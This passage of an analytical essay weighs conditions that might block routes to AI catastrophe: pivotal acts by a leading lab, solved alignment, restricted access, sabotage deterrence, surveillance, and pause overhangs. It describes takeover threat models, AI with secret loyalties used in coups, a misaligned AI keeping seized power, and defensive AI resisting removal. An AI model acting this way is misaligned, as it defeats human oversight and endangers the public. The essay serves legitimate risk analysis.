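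Axios also reported that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so could lengthen a company's lead, since rivals can't distill a model without access to it. But it would also make leads harder to measure, and a company that wrongly believed it was far ahead might start a confrontation it could not win.

Faster progress would make a short lead more valuable. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its next generation. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a nine-month lead is about 10 points. If progress became five times as fast, the same lead would be more than 50 points, about twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The rival would still reach the leader's current level nine months later, so the leader would have to use its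 advantage within that time.

The leader would also have to spend some of that time on safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and even that could use up the whole American lead over China. Lifland expects the work to take far longer. A leader that skipped this work would be trying to control the world with an AI it had little reason to trust.

### Alignment comes first

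An AI that could stop every rival could also take over the world. If its goals were wrong, using it to stabilize the world would cause the catastrophe the leader wanted to prevent. Successful stabilization is therefore not independent of the misalignment route, and it can't be more likely than the leader's success at aligning its own AI.

Stabilization can still protect people from other developers' mistakes. Suppose five companies each have an independent 80% chance of aligning their most capable system. The chance that all five succeed is only about 33%. If the first company to finish could stop the other four in time, only its success would matter, and the chance would be 80%.

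Stabilization is most likely to succeed when alignment is easy, which is when people need it least. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. The leader aligns its AI 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard, and there is a 20% chance that everything else stabilization needs is in place. Stabilization then succeeds 18% of the time in the easy case and 2% in the hard case, or 10% overall. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without stabilization is 20% in the easy case and 80% in the hard case, or 50% overall. An independent defeater with the same 10% chance of success would lower this by 5 percentage points, but stabilization lowers it by only 2.6.

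A leader might not need to align its AI as thoroughly if the AI did only one decisive task. According to Yudkowsky's reference page, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did little else. A rock painted with "2 + 2 = 4" is perfectly safe but can't do anything pivotal. Tasks that could change the world's situation tend to need general abilities, which make an AI dangerous again.

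Goertzel considers a nanny much easier to build than an AI that keeps friendly goals while improving itself without limit. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, as summarized in the reference entry *Nanny AI*, expect that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. Developments since then favor their view. Goertzel assumed that programmers would explicitly write the nanny's goals, and he conceded that the job might be harder if they poorly understood the system's inner workings. Today's developers are in that position because their models learn their behavior in training.

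He also argues that the usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power apply only when it competes with others about as capable as itself. But the instrumental convergence thesis applies whether or not an AI has rivals, and a nanny has to stay more powerful than everyone else to do its job.

### Stopping rivals and terrorists

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a company might forcibly shut down its competitors. It could hack their computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their chips, or run automated media campaigns to get them shut down legally. It could also demonstrate these abilities and threaten to use them unless its competitors stopped. Sabotaging a Chinese laboratory would amount to attacking a nuclear-armed country, and China might retaliate, or strike first if it learned of the plan.

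A coalition that relied on negotiation would be less likely to start a war than one that used sabotage, but it would need a much longer lead. Sabotage might take days, while building an alliance and waiting for adversaries to accept its offer could take years. A coalition with a lead of 6 to 12 months would therefore have to extend it, mainly through chip controls.

The United States once had a longer lead in a decisive weapon, as the only country with nuclear bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviets refused, and the United States did not go to war to stop their program. It had few bombs at first, and most of its leaders did not want another war. AI might offer more precise ways to stop a rival, but a democratic government would probably still be reluctant to attack one.

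Stopping misusers is a different task, because dangerous models may be on thousands of private computers. Goertzel's AI nanny would do it by watching everyone. Amodei wants the coalition's law enforcement and intelligence agencies to work together against threats such as terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons. He acknowledges that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A coalition that defeated every rival state could therefore still miss a laboratory making such a weapon.

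### Trusting the leader

Bostrom warns that a singleton exposes all of civilization to the failures of one decision-maker. If a single state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. The leader could make its rule permanent, with nobody outside to resist it.

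In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. An article in the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs* attacks the coalition strategy for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The objection has some force, since voters can elect an aggressive government, and people in other countries have no vote on how it uses its AI.

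Amodei himself worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments. He wants checks on both. For example, judges or a legal review panel might have an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and an independent trust already oversees Anthropic. Such checks make abuse less likely, but they take time, and a leader with only months to act would be tempted to bypass them.

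Even a leader that used its power well might not give it back. The Allies occupied Japan after World War II and restored its sovereignty in 1952. The United States had good reasons to do so, because it wanted Japan as an ally against the Soviet Union and running the country indefinitely would have been expensive. A singleton would have no rivals and so no need for allies, and AI could make governing cheap. Bostrom thinks surveillance and similar technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. Goertzel's AI nanny would be instructed to give up control, but people could not force it out if it misunderstood those instructions.

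Stabilization might help with gradual disempowerment. A country that slows automation today risks falling behind its competitors, but a singleton could reserve important work and decisions for people without that risk. Bostrom counts this ability to change competitive pressures among a singleton's advantages. The singleton would have to choose to use it, however, because stopping rival AI projects would not make a government depend on its citizens again.

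### The case against planning a pivotal act

Critch objects that an AI company can do harm just by planning to shut down its rivals. Employees leave and talk, so rivals learn of the plan, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to get ahead. Inside the company, people feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them.

Critch also argues that the danger from other AI projects doesn't imply that the first company to succeed must shut them down. He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But the first company could instead show its AI's abilities to influential outsiders and help governments regulate the industry. Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but AI developers should not be the ones preparing to use them.

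Tegmark makes a similar argument about countries. If the West races to build AI with general human-level abilities, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a suicide race because both sides lose if either builds an AI that nobody can control. He wants countries to develop controllable "tool AI" and hold back anything more general until its makers can show that it is safe. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race toward superintelligence. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but his worry that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first gives American companies a reason to hurry.

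A small increase in risk from racing can outweigh the benefit of planning for stabilization. Suppose that without a plan, there is a 2% chance of successful stabilization, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if nobody stabilizes the world. The total risk is 0.98 × 30%, or 29.4%. If planning raises the chance of stabilization to 6% but racing raises the chance of catastrophe without stabilization to 35%, the total risk becomes 0.94 × 35%, or 32.9%. The plan reduces the total risk only if racing adds less than about 1.3 points to the 30%.

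Defenders of pivotal acts reply that no other plan ends the dangerous period. Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that destroys everything. Dealing 1% more slowly does not change which ace comes first. The cards that matter are those that stop the dealing or greatly raise the share of red aces.

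This argument is a good reply to people who propose only minor safety measures. It does not show that one actor has to do the job, because a strict treaty between rivals would also stop dangerous AI development. A delay can help too, if researchers use it to make a good outcome more likely. In *Stages of Survival*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers whether human-level AI might stay so expensive to build that only a few groups ever have it. That would make a pivotal act unnecessary, provided those groups could control their AI and restrict access to it. But the cost of a given level of capability has been falling quickly, so high costs would probably limit the number of groups only for a while.

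### The chance that all five premises hold

A 25% chance that some actor gains a large enough lead seems fair. Today's leads are short, but much faster progress could make them decisive. If someone gains such a lead, there is perhaps a 50% chance that their AI does what they intend and, if it does, a 40% chance that they can stop rivals and misusers without a war. Each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them accounts for the correlations that complicated Soares's list of requirements. The chance that somebody stabilizes the world is therefore about 5%.

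If that actor has a 60% chance of using its power well, and then a 70% chance of preserving or returning self-government, the probability of the common defeater falls to about 2%. An optimist who put the five chances at 40%, 70%, 60%, 80% and 80% would get about 11%. On the lower estimates, a leader that stopped everyone else would be more likely than not to abuse its power or keep it.

The estimate for the lead is the easiest to revise with new evidence. If one company produced results that no competitor could match for a year, a decisive lead would look considerably more likely. If competitors kept making the same discoveries within weeks of one another, even 25% would be too high.

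## Conditions that block only some routes

Some conditions would make AI much less dangerous but leave some routes to catastrophe open. People often mistake these partial defeaters for common-mode ones because they treat a single route as the whole risk from AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has called for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that this assumes people can solve alignment once and then safely resume building AI. Cappelen and colleagues also count alignment as enough for survival, which they can do because they set aside how AI would destroy humanity, whether through weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment.

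A loose definition can hide the gap too. If people call an AI system misaligned whenever its actions turn out badly, every AI catastrophe counts as a failure of alignment, and solving alignment blocks all four routes by definition. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused a disaster, anyone judging by results would have to say this AI had been misaligned all along. He wants people to judge alignment against a target they chose beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

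### Solved alignment

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines alignment more narrowly, as an AI trying to do what its designers or users want. Reliably building such systems would block the misalignment route but leave the misuse route open, because the designers or users might want something terrible. Solving alignment could make misuse more likely, since a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that has other goals. And if a misaligned AI would be powerful enough to subjugate humanity, an aligned one could do it for its owner.

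An AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter would refuse to help one group dominate the rest. But the same training methods work for other goals. The developers of Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, acknowledged that their method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, warn of deliberate misuse of alignment methods but don't want the research to stop, because without safeguards criminals and terrorists could use AI much more easily.

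Solving alignment can be worthwhile even if it encourages misuse. Suppose misalignment has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and misuse has an independent 10% chance, for a total of 37%. If solving alignment removed the first risk and doubled the second, the total would fall to 20%. The risk from misuse would have to rise to 37%, almost four times its original level, to cancel the benefit.

Two countries could still go to war even if the AI on both sides were perfectly obedient. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. Aligned AI removes only the last danger. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments may both expect to win a war. A government may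 also strike early because it fears, perhaps mistakenly, that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. Aligned AI could help keep the peace by monitoring arms control agreements, but only if governments chose to use it that way.

Obedient AI would probably speed up gradual disempowerment, since companies have more reason to replace their staff with machines that follow instructions. Individually well-behaved systems can also produce bad results together. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Organizations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The result is only suggestive because, as Großmann concedes, nobody had established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

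### Svarc's defense of alignment

Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that alignment will save humanity. They argue that companies will build AI workers to serve their own interests, often at other people's expense, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and power. Svarc replies that neither point shows that AI would destroy humanity.

Svarc replies in part that conflict does not imply destruction. Nation-states make long-term plans, favor their own citizens and come into conflict with other people, but that alone is a weak reason to expect them to destroy humanity. A convincing argument would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and leaders likely to use them, and Svarc finds no comparable account of how conflict with AI would end in destruction.

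Svarc also argues that seeking power does not imply seeking it whatever the consequences. A father needs some resources to care for his children, but more power is not always in his interest. An AI might likewise want power but also want to defer to people or avoid violence. To show that it would probably destroy humanity, Cappelen and colleagues would have to defend what Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk, the stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI does best overall by pursuing power even if doing so destroys humanity.

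Svarc also finds their experimental evidence weak. They cite a paper by Shah and colleagues on models that learn the wrong goal. In one example, a model that evaluates arithmetic expressions asks a needless question before answering. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

Svarc is right that the argument has a gap, but the comparison with a father gets weaker as AI becomes more powerful. A father who tried to seize control of his city would probably go to prison. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, answering a similar objection, argue that a sufficiently superior AI could take power easily, so it would give up little by trying. It would also have much to gain if its goal had no natural limit, like "maximize pleasure" as opposed to "have fun tonight". The disagreement depends partly on how easy a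 takeover becomes and partly on whether the AI cares about anything that a takeover would damage.

The table below shows how much Svarc's reply could lower the total risk, using the estimates of the "cultural plateau fan" from Cappelen and colleagues' survival-story table. This person puts the chance of extremely powerful AI at 66.5%, of alignment at 20% and of oversight at 10%. The last column adds the other three routes, assuming each has an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe once AI is that powerful.

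| Chance that alignment succeeds | Catastrophe from misalignment | Catastrophe from any of the four routes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 53% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 90% | 6% | 22% |
| 100% | 0% | 18% |

Svarc says that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown a 90% chance of alignment to be unreasonable, but he does not say that alignment is likely. Someone who loses a reason for pessimism without gaining one for optimism might raise their estimate of the chance of alignment from 20% to about 50%, which would cut the total risk by a quarter. Even certainty that alignment will succeed would leave the total risk at 18%.

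### Restricted access to strong models

Companies could instead let only a few trusted people use their strongest models. This can prevent misuse that filtering dangerous requests would miss, because a harmful project can consist of harmless-looking requests. Großmann describes a small hacking group that would give up on an unfamiliar computer system without an AI to explain its design, interpret its logs and adapt existing code to it. If the AI can't tell such a group from honest engineers, it can't fully help the engineers without also helping the group.

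The danger also depends on the kind of access. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, anyone who can send a model messages can try to write prompts that bypass its safeguards. A customer who can train the model further may be able to remove those safeguards. Someone who has the model's weights can do both and can also alter its internal workings directly. Publishing the weights gives everyone all of these options.

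If one user in a million would attempt a catastrophic attack, 100 million users would include about 100 such people. A group of 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including even one, and less if the company vetted them well. But thieves could undo this protection by stealing the weights, which would give them the same control over the model as its developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe security breaches.

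Tight restriction would leave a few people with a near-monopoly on aligned, superhuman AI, which could give them more power than any existing technology does. They might secretly take control of a country, or manipulate its people into accepting them as leaders. Restriction therefore replaces many weak potential misusers with a few very strong ones. It may also worsen gradual disempowerment, because citizens without good AI would have less leverage over companies and officials who had it.

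Restricting access to a model does little to reduce the risk from misalignment, since a misaligned model can do serious damage inside the company that built it. It also doesn't stop rival governments from building their own models. A compromise would be to let many people use a model under supervision while keeping the weights secret. This would spread the benefits more widely, but the company would still decide who could use the model and for what.

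### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to stop any state from using AI to dominate the others. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage its AI project, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to wreck the project before anyone can use it, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

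Rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China could see enough of the other's AI work for deterrence to be reliable. Spies can watch chips and data centers, but a better algorithm is harder to notice. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A state might therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack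 a harmless project such as a Chinese stockpile of chips for a national cloud service.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Its opponent's spies detect 90% of real bids, but also raise the alarm in 10% of the years without a bid. An alarm then has about a 68% chance of being false, and one real bid in ten still goes unnoticed.

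Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and to let one another verify what their data centers are doing. This would help, but it requires some of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also object, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its program loses it just as surely as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well race and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still forces a racing state to spend heavily on protection and may steer it away from the riskiest methods.

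They most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. If the threat worked, it would therefore also reduce the risk of misalignment. It would make war over a bid for dominance less likely, though carrying out the threat could itself start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favors deterrence over racing, but warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if projects were so well protected that only missile strikes could stop them.

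Threatening data centers does not deter a terrorist who has already downloaded a model, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose separate measures to keep dangerous AI away from such people. MAIM also does not prevent gradual disempowerment, because a state that replaces its clerks and drivers with AI is not bidding for world dominance, and its rivals are probably doing the same.

### When partial defeaters cover everything together

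Partial defeaters, which each block only some routes, can together block every route. Suppose one condition blocks misalignment and conflict, another blocks misuse and gradual disempowerment, and each has a 70% chance of holding. Both conditions must hold to block all four routes. If they are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If they always hold or fail together, it is 70%. If they never fail together, there is a 60% chance that one of them fails, so the chance that both hold is 40%.

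The probability of catastrophe is therefore at most 51%, 30% or 60%, depending on how the two conditions are related. With a single common defeater that has a 70% chance of holding, the cap would simply be 30%.

Common defeaters protect less when they tend to fail together, but two partial defeaters that block different routes are more likely to block every route when they tend to hold together. If each open route in the example has an independent 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is about 28% when the conditions always hold together, 40% when they are independent, and 45% when they never fail together. A competent world would also reduce the risk here.

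If each condition blocks only one route, all of them must hold to block every route, so a longer list needs more reliable conditions. Four independent conditions that each have a 90% chance of holding would all hold only about 66% of the time. A list also fails to block every route if all its conditions leave the same route open. Solved alignment, restricted access and deterrence by sabotage all leave gradual disempowerment open, so together they would not be a common defeater even if all three were certain to hold.

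| | Misalignment | Misuse | Multipolar conflict | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved alignment | Blocked | Open, perhaps worse | Mostly open | Open, perhaps faster |
| Restricted access | Mostly open | Reduced for outsiders, open for insiders | Open | Open, perhaps worse |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Reduced if it stops automated AI research | Open, except for bids for dominance | Reduced or increased | Open |

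## Defeaters that create new dangers

A condition that blocks all four routes to catastrophe can in effect open a fifth if the means of keeping it in place are dangerous. For example, a police force able to stop every terrorist could also stop every protest, and an actor strong enough to disarm its rivals could make itself their permanent ruler.

### Risk removed and risk added

The leak, which is the probability of catastrophe that remains while a defeater holds, includes any danger the defeater brings with it. Suppose the risk is 40% without a defeater, and that the defeater would remove all of it but bring a 5% risk of its own. If it has a 30% chance of holding, the total is:

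0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5% = 29.5%

A perfectly safe defeater would have lowered the total risk to 28%, so the new danger adds only 1.5 points. If the defeater's own risk were 20%, the total would be 34%. At 40%, the defeater would add as much risk as it removed, and above that it would raise the total.

Someone who estimates a 3% risk of AI catastrophe without a defeater should reject even the version of a global surveillance system that carries a 5% danger. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous such a system would be and still disagree about whether to build it.

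Both figures must cover the same dangers. A dictator might use AI to seize power with or without a global ban, so only the amount by which the ban raises that risk counts against it.

An attempt can also do harm when it fails. A government might build a surveillance system to enforce a treaty, then keep the system after the treaty collapses. In the example, the defeater has a 30% chance of holding and lowers the risk by 35 points if it does, so the attempt is worthwhile only if trying adds less than 10.5 points of risk. If the chance were 5%, as in the earlier estimate for an effective capability ceiling, the limit would be 1.75 points.

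### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can uninvent a technology. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everyone refused to make one, a few people would destroy cities.

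Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems that involve vital national security. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of humanity as devastation, so civilization could be devastated without permanently collapsing. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

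Most remedies he considers are partial. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon is enough. He concludes that general protection requires both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers can send police or a drone if something looks suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

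Bostrom thinks combining policing with global governance would stabilize most vulnerabilities, which makes the combination close to a common defeater. Policing would stop misuse by individuals. Global governance could forbid war and a race to superintelligence, and limit automation that benefits each company but disempowers people in general.

Bostrom grants that surveillance and world government could also help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority police everyone's life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Waiting until the danger is obvious would reduce this risk, but a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. Bostrom calls building the system early and leaving it mostly unused "turnkey totalitarianism", and he accepts that this carries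 a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system fully. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis, and he offers no overall verdict. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

A ban on advanced AI could start with much less surveillance, because inspectors can watch chips instead of people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China send chips only to licensed customers and audit them. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the earlier example of a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, about 3,200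 of them could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a month. But anyone breaking the ban would have to gather and power them in secret.

Inspections would also have to expand as training got cheaper. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that are serious about stopping the spread of AI to restrict downloadable models and perhaps researchers' movements. They also expect the next dangerous technology to bring similar demands, so that a response to one emergency would permanently expand state power.

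The historical examples are mixed. Courts and later administrations rolled back American restrictions on encryption, but the surveillance that began in response to dynamite attacks kept expanding. A chip-based ban therefore seems unlikely to lead to tyranny in its first few years, but the risk seems to grow the longer the ban has to last.

### How a stabilizer could lose control of its own AI to a coup

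People who attempt a coup have always needed many helpers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to take power partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for human helpers, even in established democracies.

The simplest way to stage a coup with AI is for a head of state or a general to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Alternatively, the people who build an AI could give it a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service with an army that trusts them, and later seize the capital for the person who trained them. A small group could also keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons design,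 strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until a coup was easy.

An actor that stabilized the world would probably have what all three methods require, because it would need better AI than anyone else to stop its rivals, AI systems that carry out its decisions quickly, and enough secrecy to keep rivals from striking first. Its leaders' good intentions would not be enough protection, because somebody else with access to the AI could take control of it. If twenty engineers each had an independent 1% chance of successfully inserting a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%.

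The plotters would also have to trust their AI to carry out the coup. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power it had seized for them.

Tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, the army mutinied, the people revolted or another country won a war. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies, an army of obedient machines wouldn't mutiny, and an AI instructed to preserve the regime could outlast its founder. If dictatorships had a 5% chance of ending each year, fewer than 1% would last a century. If AI lowered that chance to 0.05%, about 95% would last a century and 61% would last a thousand years. Lasting tyranny therefore counts as permanent disempowerment.

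### What happens when a pause ends

A pause in AI development can create danger later. If chipmakers keep improving their products during the pause, developers who resume training can use years of improvements at once, a situation known as an overhang. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, quotes Nora Belrose's warning that better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause, and 256 times faster after twenty years. PauseAI takes the concern seriously but sees strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. It also wants the pause to cover chip improvements.

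*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives formulas for how large the effect could be. In its economic model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing used for research doubles the speed of research. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. After a two-year pause, developers would have 16 times as much computing and could do research four times as fast. If they used all of it the way they did before the pause, the 18 months would shrink to about six and a half.

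Progress might not fully catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that progress in AI tends to encourage more progress, so a paused field would lose some momentum. It also asks how much worse a sudden jump would be than the same progress spread over two years. A jump would give safety researchers less time with each generation of models, and everyone else less time to adapt.

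The main reply is that safety research can continue during the pause. Amodei wants to slow capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In Gan's model, stored computing could even help. A company that starts a year late can follow the original 18-month path using one eighth of its computing for capability research instead of one half, and it can use much of the rest for safety. In a scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, a company that works on safety first and then follows the original path can lower the risk to 8% with a delay of no more than a year.

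These percentages depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan fits this productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgments. At the fitted value, a company that puts all its computing into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. If the true productivity is below 57% of the fitted value, no policy can keep the monthly risk under the scenario's ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

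The effect of an overhang depends on the rules for restarting. If every company may use all its chips on the day the pause ends, competition will push companies to use most of those chips for capability research. A rule that phased in the chips' use for training would preserve much more of the pause's benefit.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finds that, under many assumptions, the best plan for people alive today is to reach human-level AI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A late pause lets researchers study the systems they are worried about, but leaves little room for error if they become dangerous sooner than expected. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

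Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would pause even later, once AI outperforms top experts. In the scenario Rodriguez and Cox summarize, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. A citizens' dividend would support people without jobs, but governments would no longer depend on their work. A long pause at that level of AI could therefore hold off a superintelligent takeover and still end in gradual disempowerment.

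### Careful developers who fall behind

If only one country pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader stays ahead if it pauses for less than 12 months, but its lead will be smaller when it restarts.

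Gan also finds that, in the model, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Rules that reserve fixed shares of computing for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly.

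Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, discussed the companies' temporary slowdowns with Fortune in September 2026. He wants pacing to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading developers, and he wants companies to use the extra time for serious preventive controls. Without such controls, a careful company can give up part of its lead for little gain in safety.

### Enforcement that starts a war

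A shared pause avoids handing the lead to anyone, but only if each side can respond when the other cheats. The time to respond shrinks as computing power grows. In Gan's example, a follower who secretly resumes research needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it resumes at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumes two years later. If it takes four months to detect the violation, confirm it and try diplomacy, eight months remain before the follower catches up in the first case. Fewer than two remain in the second, so force looks much more attractive.

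The two countries could accept more monitoring as the response time shrinks, but eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them, which in the example happens after 18.9 months. Cooperation can last 25.5 months if both sides do matched and verified safety research, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Neither change alone comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A.

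Enforcement by force can backfire even if it doesn't immediately start a war. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in a larger, secret program. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programs that turned out not to exist. A similar mistake about a secret AI project in a nuclear-armed country could be catastrophic.

Small yearly risks of this kind add up. Suppose each year of a ban has a 2% chance that one power attacks another's suspected AI project, and that one such attack in ten leads to a catastrophic war. The yearly risk is only 0.2%, but over thirty years it comes to about 6%, slightly more than the 5% danger in the opening example.

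### Defenses that nobody can switch off

Defensive AI could open a slower path to losing control. An AI that has to stop intruders within seconds can't wait for a person to approve each response, so staff get less practice doing this work themselves. After some years, an organization that distrusts its defensive AI may be unable to switch it off without exposing itself to attack.

Ordinary security software already has deep access to the computers it protects. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The software had no goals of its own, and technicians could remove the faulty file. A defensive AI with equally deep access and bad goals could resist removal.

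People could keep the ability to switch off AI defense systems by running regular drills without them and by using defenses that need no AI, such as air filters and separate backup networks. This costs money and makes everyday defense slower. The drills also give an attacker who knows their schedule a good time to strike.

### What safeguards cost

The usual protection against abuse is to divide authority. Suppose one official controls a system that can shut down dangerous AI projects, with a 10% chance of abusing it and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to use it in an emergency. If three such officials, acting independently, must all agree, the chance of abuse falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one blocks a necessary shutdown rises to 27%. If any two of the three can authorize a shutdown, both chances are about 2.8%.

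Majority rule therefore does better than a single official on both counts, provided the officials are independent. They are not independent if one president appoints them all, or if they all take advice from AIs that share a secret loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the strongest systems among several groups, and buying AI for critical government work from several suppliers. Sharing access makes a coup harder, but it gives thieves more places to steal a model from and may shorten the lead needed for stabilization.

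Bostrom suggests a similar division for surveillance. Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they needed. This might prevent a single faction from activating the system on its own, but waiting for several approvals may make the system too slow to stop an attack that takes an hour to prepare.

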